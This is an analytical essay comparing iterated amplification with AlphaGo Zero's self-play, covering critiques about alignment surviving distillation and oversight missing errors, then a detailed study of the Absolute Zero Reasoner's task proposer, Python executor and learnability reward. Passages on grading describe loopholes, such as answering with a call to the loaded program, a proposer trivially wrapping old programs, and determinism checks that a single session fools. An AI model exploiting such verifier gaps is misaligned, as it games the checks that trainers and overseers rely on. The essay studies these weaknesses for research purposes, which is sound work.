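Errors can accumulate as $X$ becomes more capable. Suppose $X$ gets 99% of three-step questions right, its errors are independent, and at each level it copies any errors in its training answers. Each correct answer requires two correct subanswers, so accuracy would fall to about 98% at the next level, then 96%, 92%, and 85% for the longest trails of up to 63 steps. Accuracy need not fall this far, because a network that sees many mostly correct answers can learn the rule behind them, and because $H$ keeps producing new answers with a better $X$. But if $X$ had answered 30 instead of 31 in the first step, $H$ could not have noticed.

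The locker problem has a right answer that doesn't depend on who asks. Christiano and colleagues have harder questions in mind, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. Here $H$ might ask $X$ to compare how useful the designs are, what they cost and what could go wrong, and copies of $X$ could split these into questions about particular routes, groups of passengers or maintenance bills. To combine the answers, $H$ has to decide how much disruption during construction is worth accepting for faster journeys later. $X$ is supposed to learn these value judgments from the combined answers while it learns to forecast passenger numbers.

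### A question has no winner

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as closely related to expert iteration "except that it uses no external reward function". In expert iteration, the search looks for winning moves and the rules of the game define winning, whereas in iterated amplification only $H$'s choices define a good answer. This would allow the method to handle questions that no program can score, but it is also where the comparison with Go is weakest.

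Charlie Steiner raised the problem in a comment on the post. He wrote that MCTS works as amplification because the program can evaluate future positions and because someone eventually wins, which stops the network's move probabilities from "departing reality entirely". Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general.

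Steiner later took back part of his comment. He had misunderstood the "tree" in Christiano's scheme, and he found the analogy much tighter once he realised that it meant splitting a task into parts. Gurkenglas suggested that iterated amplification is grounded as well, since at some point the person has to answer without a model to consult. Steiner accepted this for the collection of training data but kept his main point that someone wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random, while the model in iterated amplification receives no comparable signal.

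The difference matters from the first round. A new Go network plays nonsense moves, but its games still end with a winner under the rules, so the results contain information about which positions are better. $H$ can't use the nonsense answers that a new $X$ produces, so the only useful training answers at this stage come from questions that $H$ can answer unaided.

It also matters later, when something has gone wrong. In Go, lost games correct the network's overestimates. But suppose that in iterated amplification, $H$ always forgets to ask about maintenance when comparing transit systems. $X$ learns to ignore maintenance, $H$ combines answers from copies of $X$ that ignore it, and nothing in the loop corrects the omission. Training could converge smoothly to a wrong fixed point. Steiner's objection therefore weakens the argument, because AlphaGo Zero's stability is poor evidence that a loop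 without a winner will be stable.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano replied that this worry partly motivated the experiments, in which he and his colleagues used five small algorithmic tasks to test whether the loop could learn at all without an external reward.

| Task | Example of a question | How $H$ splits it | Questions put to $H$ in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where do 13 steps from this locker lead? | Halve the number of steps | 7,000 |
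| Sequential assignments | What is the value of $x$, if $x$ depends on $y$ and $z$? | Find $y$ and $z$, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values matching 0\*\*1\*\* add up to? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |
| Union find | What label does this point's group have? | Find a point nearer the label and ask about that one | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from $x$ to $y$? | Find the first stop on the way, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |

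Training on the shortest-path task most closely resembles the way AlphaGo Zero improves. To find the first stop, $H$ asks $X$ the same question, gets a second candidate by asking $X$ again or picking a random neighbour, and keeps whichever is closer to the destination. Early on, $X$'s suggestions are worthless, so the useful candidates come from the random neighbours. As $X$ learns to judge distances, the comparison improves its suggestions, much as search improves a Go network's moves.

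A hand-written program played $H$, so no people took part. A second network, $H'$, learned to imitate how the program split problems and combined answers, so that the researchers could consult the program less often. $X$ then trained on answers that $H'$ produced with $X$'s help. For this help, the researchers used a running average of $X$'s recent parameters instead of its newest ones, because early tests suggested that this made training more stable. They increased the problem size from 8 to 64, raising it each time $X$ predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly.

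As a baseline, the researchers trained the same kind of model by supervised learning on the true answers. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks with "at worst a modest slowdown" in training steps, and took about twice as much computation per question because it had to generate its own answers. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples, while iterated amplification needed only the thousands of calls to $H$ in the table, since learning to split a problem is much easier than learning to solve it.

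These results are encouraging, and better than Steiner's worry might suggest. A loop can be stable without a reward, and errors in the subanswers don't have to overwhelm it. But the program that played $H$ always split the questions correctly, and it received the true answer whenever it asked for a basic fact, such as the contents of one locker, so $X$ was bound to be right if it reached the fixed point. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real questions. They also had to choose a range of training questions broad enough to include every subquestion $H$ might ask, which was easy for lockers but would be much harder for transit systems.

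For real questions they rely on the argument that teams of people often outperform individuals, and that copies of $X$ should be easier to coordinate than people because they have no conflicting interests and can work one after another. Even if ten copies together do only slightly better than one, their answer is still worth training on.

### Capability, alignment and distillation

The only measure of success in Go is the ability to win. Alex Mennen's *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (2018) points out that this hides the distinction between capability and alignment, on which Christiano's argument depends. A Go program could be aligned but weak if it tries to win but usually fails. It could also be capable but misaligned. For example, MCTS using a network that rates positions more or less arbitrarily will skilfully steer games towards highly rated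 positions, whether or not they win.

AlphaGo Zero is slightly misaligned in this sense whenever its network overrates a bad position. Mennen argued that search raises both capability and alignment by correcting the network's biased values, while distillation lowers both because it copies the search imperfectly. AlphaGo Zero works because the gain from search is larger than the loss from distillation. He concluded that iterated amplification should aim for the same balance, in which distillation may do some harm as long as the next round of amplification can repair it.

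Christiano's induction requires alignment to survive every round intact. Mennen's argument, made in a forum post that received no replies, requires only that the damage be repairable, which seems more realistic. The difficulty is then how to repair it. In Go, the repair relies on the rules, but Mennen replaces them with a human overseer, who can't repair damage they can't recognise. His distinction also shows that AlphaGo Zero's record provides little evidence about alignment, since anything that made the program worse at pursuing the goal would have appeared as lost games.

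Ofer's main objection was to distillation. He wrote that training a network to match a set of outputs is not safe in general, and that making this step safe seemed to him the hardest part of the approach. A network can agree with the amplified system on nearly every training question and still behave very differently on an unusual one. In Go, the search can overrule a bad suggestion from the network before a move is played, but in iterated amplification the distilled $X$ may answer users directly, and its copies help produce the training data for the next round.

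Wei Dai, another commenter, referred him to an earlier post in which Christiano had discussed remedies, including adversarial training (searching for inputs on which the model behaves badly and training on them) and tools for inspecting what a network has learned. Christiano wrote there that all of these looked very difficult but that he had met no convincing deal-breakers. Ofer doubted that a system restricted in this way could keep up with unrestricted competitors. He gave a 5% chance that building an aligned agent this way would take at most twice as long as building an unrestricted one, and a 30% chance that it would take at most ten times as long. These are one person's guesses, but the objection is central to the argument, because even a perfect improvement operator preserves alignment only until the next distillation.

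Other complaints concern only the accuracy of Christiano's description. He wrote that the amplification scheme in AlphaGo Zero is MCTS plus "using a rollout to see who wins", but AlphaGo Zero's search, unlike that of earlier versions, has no rollouts. His phrase "once we have these two functions" could also suggest that the network is trained first and the search added afterwards, when the search chooses the moves from the first self-play game. Correcting both passages changes none of the premises. The program does play its self-play games to the end to see who wins, and those results are the outside signal that iterated amplification lacks.

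### Attempts with language models

Iterated amplification is one of several proposals for scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. Smaller projects use parts of the loop, though, and some use its name.

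Deep Cogito, a company in San Francisco, claims to use iterated amplification in full. According to *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), its models use extra computation to reach a better answer, for example by reasoning at length, checking answers and sampling several responses, and then learn to produce the result directly. The company applies this in every domain, including those without a verifier. *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) compares the process with AlphaGo's search and claims that the largest model matches a version of DeepSeek's R1 while using reasoning chains 60% shorter. Successful distillation should shorten reasoning, but these are the company's own figures, and they compare finished models that differ in training data as well as method. Deep Cogito calls the method an alignment strategy, but the results it reports measure capability.

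In other work, the improved answers come from a bigger model, so the model being trained doesn't learn from an amplified version of itself. *SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline in which a DeepSeek teacher model generates five million examples. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) has a model call itself on parts of a long input, much like the delegation in Christiano's scheme, but the small model trained to do this learned from the filtered output of a model with 480 billion parameters. Training a student to catch up with its teacher can't show whether a model could keep improving on itself.

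*D-CORE* (2026) comes closer. One model splits a task that involves using software tools, solves the parts, and then trains on its own combined solution. But the researchers gave it reference solutions while it was splitting the tasks, and found that these mattered most to how well it split them. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses subquestions as hints for problems that a model keeps getting wrong, and trains the model to solve the same problems without the hints. The training uses RLVR, so a program still checks the final answers.

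The most direct evidence about grounding comes from *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The model splits a task and hands the parts to copies of itself, which can split them again. A program can usually check the final result, but the subtasks have no answer key because the model invents them as it works. So before each copy starts, the model writes a list of weighted criteria for success, and afterwards it scores the copy's work against them.

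These scores helped little and inconsistently as rewards when the researchers had not first trained the model to write good criteria. The researchers also could not train the criteria on success in the overall task. The same network writes the criteria and does the work, and they feared that the two would adapt to each other until scores rose without the work improving. Instead, they had the model attempt the same subtask several times, used a verifier or an outside judge to determine which attempts succeeded, and rewarded criteria that ranked the successes above the failures. With this training, the system beat earlier recursive agents by an average of 5.38 points on one text-based benchmark and 13.14 on another.

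The trained scores also worked better as rewards than the judge's own verdicts, so a model's opinion of its delegated work can be very useful. That opinion first had to be tied to outside results, as Steiner's comment would predict. Lyu and colleagues train the model to delegate well but do not distil the whole tree of work into a single direct answer, so they test only half of Christiano's loop.

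Two other experiments bear on how much such loops can improve a model. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model learns from its own programs in a small language for transforming text, with an exact interpreter as the verifier and no stronger model involved. The trained model improved steadily, but the original overtook it in every run when both had many attempts at each problem. Training had made rare successes common without adding new ones. *Better, Faster* (2026) trains a small model for five rounds on its own solutions to medical exam questions. With two standard methods, accuracy rose at first and then fell, possibly because the model trained too much on easy questions. With a method that collected more hard questions, accuracy kept rising, but by less each round.

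Both loops seem to have been approaching a fixed point, consistent with Christiano's first premise, but one close to where they started, whereas AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to beating every earlier version of AlphaGo. The two loops were small experiments, and sampling many answers and keeping the good ones is probably a much weaker operator than a search with access to the exact result of each move.

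## How the Absolute Zero Reasoner sets, checks and solves its own tasks

A Go program that plays against itself always has a well-matched opponent, because both sides use the same network and improve together. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, call this a natural curriculum, a series of tasks that get harder as the learner gets better. In their simple simulated contests, agents learned to block, duck, tackle and fool each other.

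A model that solves programming or maths problems has no opponent. Any fixed collection of problems eventually becomes too easy for it, and problems drawn at random would mostly be trivial or impossible. Extending self-play to a single learner was still in progress when *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) reviewed the field. One solution is to add a second role that sets the tasks. The designer must then ensure that the tasks are solvable and hard enough to be worth attempting.

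### Earlier systems that set their own tasks

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed a program that searches for a new task and a change to its own problem-solver at the same time. It accepts a pair only if the old solver fails the task, the changed solver succeeds, and the changed solver can still do every earlier task. The search starts with candidates that are short and quick to check, so it tends to find the simplest task that the solver can't yet do. At the start, copying an input to the output qualifies. Once the solver can copy anything, copying tasks no longer count as new, but doing an old task with less time or memory still counts.

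Every PowerPlay task includes a fixed procedure for deciding whether the solver has succeeded, which serves as a rule-based verifier. Re-testing the old tasks can take up most of the computation. The invented tasks may also be useless for anything else, and Schmidhuber accepts that practising them could slow the solver down on a task that somebody cares about. *First Experiments with PowerPlay* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) tested the idea on a neural network, which kept adding skills and often reused parts of old ones.

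Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, use one policy, Alice, to set tasks and another, Bob, to solve them. The two take turns controlling the same agent. Alice acts in the environment and then stops. Bob must either undo what she did or, after a reset, repeat it. In the version with a reset, every task has a solution because Alice has just carried it out. The method only works in environments that a program can reset or where actions are at least nearly reversible.

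If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, their rewards are

$$R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A), \qquad R_B = -\gamma\, t_B$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. If Bob runs out of time, $t_B$ is whatever Alice left of the total allowance. Suppose the allowance is 80 steps. If Alice takes 10 and Bob needs 25, she earns $15\gamma$. If Bob fails the same task, $t_B$ is 70 and she earns $60\gamma$. But if she wanders about for 30 steps before Bob fails, $t_B$ is only 50 and she earns $20\gamma$. Alice therefore does best by finding the simplest task that Bob can't complete, which is what PowerPlay's search also looks for.

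In a maze with a light switch, a key switch and a door, Alice at first touched nothing, then learned to set tasks that involved one object, and later two and three. An untrained Alice that acted at random never set tasks that involved more than one. Bob's practice also helped him learn the target task faster. In that task, he started in the dark and had to reach a flag behind the door. The benefit shrank when the researchers changed how often the light was on during practice, so that Bob mostly learned to leave the switch alone or turn it off. Alice's reward depends only on how many steps she and Bob take, so it doesn't favor tasks that prepare him for the flag.

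*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes a proposer-solver system that OpenAI built for robotic manipulation in 2021, in which the proposer earns a reward when the solver fails. The paper applies the same two roles to language models.

### One model in two roles

Zhao and colleagues published *Absolute Zero* in May 2025, and it later appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Absolute Zero is their name for a general scheme in which a model learns without any tasks from outside. They built the Absolute Zero Reasoner, or AZR, to try it. AZR is a single language model that plays two roles under different instructions. As the **proposer** it writes small Python programs, and as the **solver** it answers questions about them. A Python executor checks the programs and the answers.

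RLVR maximises a model's average score on a fixed collection of questions $\mathcal{D}$. Absolute Zero replaces the collection with the model's own proposals:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta^{\text{propose}}(\cdot \mid z),\; (x,\,y^*) \sim f_e(\cdot \mid \tau)}\big[\, r^{\text{propose}}(\tau, \pi_\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta^{\text{solve}}(\cdot \mid x)}[\,r^{\text{solve}}(y, y^*)\,]\,\big]\Big]$$

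Here $z$ is a few earlier tasks shown to the model as examples, and $\tau$ is the new task it proposes. The function $f_e$ represents the executor, which turns $\tau$ into a question $x$ with a reference answer $y^*$. The proposer's reward depends on how well the task suits the current solver, the solver's reward depends on whether its answer $y$ is right, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two rewards. Both roles use the same parameters $\theta$, so training on one also changes how the model performs the other.

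One training step goes as follows:

1. For two of the three types of task, the model reads six earlier tasks, drawn at random, and writes a program and an input that differ from them. For the third type, it reads one earlier program and writes inputs and a short message about it.
2. The executor runs the programs, records their outputs and throws out invalid proposals.
3. The solver attempts each remaining task eight times, and its success rate determines the proposer's reward.
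4. The solver answers a batch of tasks of each type, and the executor grades the answers.
5. The model updates on the rewards from both roles.

Each step covers 64 examples for each combination of role and task type, which makes 192 proposals and 192 answers. A full run has 500 steps.

The earlier tasks come from stores called buffers, one for each type of task. Zhao and colleagues started them with one trivial program that returns its input unchanged. The untrained model then wrote new programs, using earlier ones as examples, until it had 256 programs, or four batches' worth. Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without the trivial program. They also tried starting from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises, which raised coding scores early on, but the final level was about the same.

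Every valid proposal enters a buffer, even if it earns no reward, so a task that is far too easy can still serve as an example for later proposals or fill a gap when a batch has too few valid new tasks. Only the reward discourages the proposer from writing more tasks like it.

### One program, three tasks

AZR's tasks all come from a triplet $(p, i, o)$ of a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. Take a program that adds the two largest numbers in a list:

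```python
def f(numbers):
    return sum(sorted(numbers)[-2:])
```

With the input `[3, 1, 4]`, the output is 7. Hiding one part of the triplet and asking for it gives three different tasks.

| Task | The solver sees | The solver writes | The executor accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and `[3, 1, 4]` | An output | 7, or anything equal to it |
| Abduction | The program and 7 | An input | Any input for which the program returns 7 |
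| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short message | A program | Any program that also gives the right outputs for hidden inputs |

In deduction, the solver has to work out the program's one correct output without running it, by sorting the list, taking 4 and 3, and adding them.

In an abduction task, the solver is given the program and its output, 7, and must find an input that produces it. `[3, 1, 4]` is a correct answer, but so are `[3, 4]`, `[7, 0, 0]` and `[6, -2, 1]`. Because many inputs can give the same output, the executor runs the program on the solver's answer and checks whether the result is 7, rather than comparing the answer with the proposer's input. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the solver tries several lists, works out the result for each, and settles on a correct one that differs from the proposer's. The proposer can make such a task without knowing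 how to solve it, since running a program forwards is much easier than working backwards from its output. The proposer's input guarantees that an answer exists, just as Alice's actions showed that Bob's task was possible after a reset.

Induction asks for a general rule. The proposer takes a program from one of the other two buffers and writes ten inputs for it, and the executor computes the outputs. The solver sees five of the pairs. Suppose they include these two:

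- `[3, 1, 4]` gives 7
- `[9, 2, 8]` gives 17

Adding the first and last numbers would fit both examples. So would adding everything except the smallest number, or storing the answers for these two lists. But if `[1, 2, 3, 4]` is among the hidden inputs, the right output is 7, while the first-and-last rule gives 5, leaving out the smallest gives 9, and the stored answers don't cover this list. How well this check works depends on the inputs, which the model chooses itself. If all ten lists had three numbers, a program that left out the smallest would pass every test.

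Since infinitely many programs fit any set of input-output pairs, the proposer also writes a message to help the solver. The instructions forbid putting the program itself in the message, but the executor doesn't check this. In one printed example, the proposer tells the solver to sort the list, multiply each element by a number that depends on its position, and add up the results. This leaves no rule to discover, so the task is an ordinary programming exercise rather than induction in the usual sense, though it may still be good practice.

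### Admitting tasks

The executor first filters the proposals, using three tests to determine which become tasks. Induction proposals must also give a valid output for every input.

The executor first runs the program on the proposed input. The program must finish without an error and return something, which the executor stores as the reference answer. People don't have to supply the answer, and the proposer doesn't have to know it. Unlike a human-written exercise, an AZR task can't have a wrong reference answer, because the right answer is by definition whatever the program returns. If the proposer meant to add the two largest numbers but wrote a program that multiplies them, the task is still valid, and its answer is 12.

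The executor also rejects programs that use any of fifteen banned modules and functions. Some could interfere with the machine, such as `subprocess`, which starts other programs. Others would make outputs unpredictable, such as `random` and `time`. The list also includes `hashlib` and `bcrypt`, which scramble data in ways that can't feasibly be reversed, so abduction tasks built on them could be infeasible to solve. Zhao and colleagues give `shutil`, which can delete whole directories, as an example of a restricted package, but it isn't on their printed list, and a ban list blocks only the names on it. For safer execution, they recommend services that run code elsewhere.

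In the last test, the executor runs the program on the same input a second time and rejects the program if the two outputs differ, because a reference answer makes sense only if the program always gives the same output. Zhao and colleagues' definition requires the outputs to agree over any number of runs, but they check only two runs to save computation.

Two runs will miss most programs that misbehave rarely. Suppose a program departs from its usual output in 1% of runs. The chance that both test runs give the usual output is

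$$0.99^2 = 0.9801$$

so the program passes about 98% of the time. To catch it with 95% probability, the executor would need about 300 runs.

This hardly slows learning, because the resulting verifier errors are rare and random. If such a program passes, the stored output is almost certainly the usual one, so grading goes wrong only in the 1% of later runs in which the program gives a different output. A program that returned heads or tails at random would be more harmful, because the solver could only guess, but it would fail the test half the time. The proposer would earn about 0.5 for each task that passed and −1 for each that failed, so its average reward for writing such tasks would be negative.

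A less obvious gap is that the printed code performs both runs in one Python session. By default, Python can order a set of words differently each time it starts, but it keeps the same order until it stops. A program that returns the first word from a set would therefore pass however many times it ran in that session, but could give a different output when the executor grades an answer in a new one.

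The executor doesn't test whether a task is worth solving. Zhao and colleagues found that some programs revealed information about the answer in variables defined outside the main function, especially in abduction tasks. Removing these variables automatically lowered performance, so they kept them. They suggest that the solver may still learn from reasoning its way to an answer it could have copied. Removing comments from the programs also lowered performance significantly, perhaps because some tasks can't be solved without the hints in the proposer's comments. Both results slightly weaken the idea that a task hides one piece and tests only whether the solver can work it out.

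### Grading answers

The executor also grades the solver's answers. It compares Python values, so it treats `1/2` and `0.5` as equal and ignores the order of elements in a set. This avoids the errors that string comparison causes in maths checkers. For abduction it runs the original program on the solver's input, and for induction it runs the solver's program on the test inputs and requires every output to match.

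Value comparison requires Python to evaluate the answer as an expression. In the code printed in the paper, the original program is already loaded at that point. If run as printed, the code would accept `f([3, 1, 4])` as the answer to the deduction task, because that expression also evaluates to 7. Any system that grades this way has to block such answers, or the solver could earn full marks by having the executor compute the output.

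The executor grades only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. In the induction example printed in the paper, the solver wrongly labels some of the given outputs as errors and lists "corrected" values of 13 and 0, where the right ones are 17 and 5. It still writes a correct program, which would earn the full reward.

### The learnability reward

Zhao and colleagues want to reward the proposer for tasks that would improve the solver. Measuring this directly would mean training on each task and testing the model again, so they use the solver's current success rate instead. If $\bar{r}$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the **learnability reward** is

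$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With eight attempts, this gives:

| Correct attempts | Solve rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest task that the solver can still solve, although Zhao and colleagues say that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most. A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, compared with 0.5 for one that it gets right half the time. One more failure would reduce the reward from its maximum of 0.875 to zero. A reward of $\bar{r}(1 - \bar{r})$ would instead peak at a success rate of one half.

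The description fits better once chance comes in, because eight attempts give only a rough estimate of how hard a task is. Suppose the solver has a true probability $q$ of solving a task and its attempts are independent. It fails all eight with probability $(1-q)^8$, so the proposer's average reward is

$$(1 - q) - (1 - q)^8$$

For $q = 1/8$, the proposer's expected reward is only 0.53, because the solver fails every attempt about a third of the time and the proposer then gets nothing. For $q = 1/2$ it is 0.50, and for $q = 1/100$ it is 0.07. The maximum is about 0.65, at $q \approx 0.26$, so the average reward is highest for fairly hard but not extreme tasks, which the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. The best $q$ is this high only because the solver makes so few attempts. With 64 attempts per task, it would fall to about 0.06, so a more accurate estimate of the success rate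 would push the proposer towards much harder tasks.

Zhao and colleagues call the relationship between proposer and solver mildly adversarial, since one role's rewards tend to fall when the other's rise. AZR's proposer earns no reward for an impossible task, unlike the robot proposer that OpenAI rewarded for the solver's failures, so it has some incentive to set tasks the solver can solve.

A low success rate doesn't guarantee that the solver has much to learn. Suppose a program does some tedious arithmetic and returns the remainder after division by 8. A solver that guesses will be right about one time in eight, and if it gets exactly one of its attempts right, the proposer earns a reward of 0.875, even though the solver may have learned only to guess. A proposer can also make a program harder by making it needlessly complicated. In induction tasks, Zhao and colleagues found that the proposed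 programs were slightly more convoluted on average than the ones the solver wrote to do the same job.

The researchers tried several ways of steering the proposer more directly. Extra rewards for complex code, or for programs that differed from the examples, made no significant difference. They also asked the proposer to build new programs out of old ones, hoping the tasks would become progressively harder. The model often took an old program $g$ and wrote a new one that just returned $g(x)$, which met the requirement but added no difficulty.

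*CompassPlay* (2026) reports that one minus the solve rate has become a common reward for proposers, and suggests rewarding the proposer for where a task moves the solver instead. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) keeps AZR's design and examines whether a lower target difficulty would work better.

### Penalties and six baselines

Before training on the rewards, AZR adds penalties for bad answers and bad formatting:

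$$R = \begin{cases} r_{\text{role}} & \text{if the response is acceptable} \\ -0.5 & \text{if it is wrong but well formatted} \\ -1 & \text{if it has formatting errors} \end{cases}$$

A well-formatted response puts the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections. The solver earns 1 for a right answer in this format, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted response. Because a wrong answer scores higher when it is well formatted, a model that can't yet solve any tasks can still learn to write answers that the executor can read.

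The proposer's response counts as well formatted only if it also passes the executor's tests. A program that crashes earns −1, while a valid task that proves too easy or impossible earns 0, so ambitious programs are risky. If a proposal earns 0.875 when it runs but crashes half the time, its average reward is about −0.06, and the proposer would do better with an easy task that always runs and earns 0.125.

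The update then compares each reward with a baseline, so that the model becomes more likely to repeat responses that did better than usual. The common method for RLVR compares several answers to the same question with each other. AZR trains on only one answer per task, and uses the eight attempts in the learnability test just to estimate difficulty. It therefore needs a different baseline, and it calculates one for each combination of role and task type:

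$$A = \frac{r - \mu_{\text{task, role}}}{\sigma_{\text{task, role}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that combination of role and task type in the current batch. With two roles and three task types, there are six baselines. Zhao and colleagues call the method Task-Relative REINFORCE++, after REINFORCE++, an existing algorithm that uses one baseline for the whole batch.

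A single baseline would distort the updates because the same reward can be high for one role and low for another. Suppose proposals earn 0.3 on average and answers earn 0.7, with an overall average of 0.5. A proposal that earns 0.45 is above average for a proposal, but against the overall average it scores −0.05, so the update would make similar proposals less likely. Against the proposal average it scores +0.15 before scaling, so the update makes them more likely. The same problem would arise if an easy task type and a hard one shared a baseline.

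The two roles share the same parameters despite the separate baselines, because all six kinds of example update the whole model. AZR omits a penalty that many training methods use to keep a model close to its starting point.

### What people still supply

"Zero data" in the paper's title means that people supplied no questions or answers for this stage of training. AZR still depends on them for a good deal:

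- A pretrained model. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, but AZR starts from a Qwen or Llama model that has already learned Python, English and a lot of mathematics, mostly from text and code that people wrote. A network with random parameters would hardly ever write a program that runs.
- The prompts. These describe each task as an IQ test and ask for creative programs that take many steps of reasoning to work out. The printed prompts for deduction and abduction seem to have swapped one line about what should be hard to predict, so the wording may matter less than one would think.
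- The language. People designed Python and wrote its executor and libraries. Zhao and colleagues chose it and restricted AZR to programs with repeatable outputs.
- The task types. The model chooses the programs, but it can't invent a fourth kind of question about them. Zhao and colleagues tried one themselves, in which the solver predicted a program's error message, and dropped it because it used more computation without a noticeable gain.
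- The tests and rewards. People chose the banned modules, the two runs, the eight attempts, the learnability formula and the sizes of the penalties.
- The standard for judging the design. When Zhao and colleagues decided which variants to keep, they looked at performance on outside benchmarks, which consist largely of problems that people wrote. Those problems never entered the training data, but they helped decide which version of AZR the researchers kept.

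## What the Absolute Zero results show and where the gains come from

AZR never trains on benchmark problems, so its benchmark scores show whether practice on Python puzzles of its own making helps with other tasks. Zhao and colleagues ran their main experiments on two 7-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family: a general model and Coder, which has had extra training on code. Both were small even for 2025, so their scores show how much the training adds, not how well the best systems perform.

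Absolute Zero tested models on nine benchmarks. HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench contain programming problems. AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 come from American school maths competitions, and MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench are larger collections of maths problems. Every model used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, so each problem got a single answer. The overall score is the mean of the coding average and the maths average.

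### Comparison with training on human-made problems

| Model | Starting model | Curated training tasks | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before AZR | – | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Coder, before AZR | – | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| AZR | General | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| AZR | Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | General | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
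| SimpleRL-Zoo | General | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| CodeR1-12k | Instruction-tuned | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| AceCoder-Rule | Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Oat-Zero | Maths | 8,500 | 45.5 | 44.3 | 44.9 |

AZR raised Coder's overall score from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best rival trained on curated problems. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general model, and when AZR did too, it finished 1.8 points behind. AZR's lead therefore depends partly on the choice of starting model. From the same starting model, training on 57,000 curated problems worked slightly better than training without any. It is impressive that AZR came so close. It also matched Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the general model, which scored 46.7 after training on about a million worked examples and 150,000 reinforcement learning tasks.

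The maths result is more surprising, because Coder's average rose by 15.2 points although AZR trained it only on code. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with six rival models trained on curated coding problems, whose maths scores rose by an average of 0.65 points. Four of those six started from instruction-tuned models, which were already good at maths and had less room to improve. The two that started from Coder are a fairer comparison, and they gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, each less than a third of the gain with AZR.

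### How much a few problems matter

Each AIME set has only 30 problems. Coder rose from 6.7 to 20.0 on AIME 2024 by solving six problems instead of two, with one attempt at each. If a model's true success rate is 20%, its score on 30 problems has a standard error of about 7 points. Coder also solved two more problems on AIME 2025 and seven more on AMC 2023, which has 40. The 13 extra correct answers across the three sets account for 6.2 of the 15.2 points.

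The rest of the gain comes from the larger benchmarks. On MATH-500, Coder's score rose from 54.0 to 72.6, which is 93 more problems solved and far too many to be luck. The lead over rivals is less secure. Each AIME problem moves the overall score by 0.28 points, so six or seven problems would erase the lead over Open-Reasoner-Zero. In coding, AZR leads CodeR1-12k by 0.3 points.

### Larger models and Llama

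| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Coder, 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Coder, 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| General Qwen2.5, 7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| General Qwen2.5, 14B | 42.1 | 50.1 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the Coder models that bigger models gain more. But the 14B Coder started no higher than the 7B one and initially solved nothing on AIME 2024, so some of its larger gain probably reflects a poor start. The general models' overall scores rose by 7.0 points for 7B and 8.0 for 14B, a much flatter trend. The 14B general model also got worse at ordinary programming problems, falling from 78.0 to 70.7 on HumanEval+.

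On Llama-3.1-8B, AZR gained less than the 4.5 points that SimpleRL-Zoo gained by training on maths problems set by people. Most of AZR's coding improvement on this model came from LiveCodeBench, where the score rose from 0.0 to 8.5, while the MBPP+ score fell by 2.9. The initial zero may mean that the grader couldn't parse the untrained model's answers, so part of this gain could come from better formatting.

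### Which parts of AZR matter

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of AZR one at a time, using the general 7B model.

| Version | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AZR | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Proposer prompted but not trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
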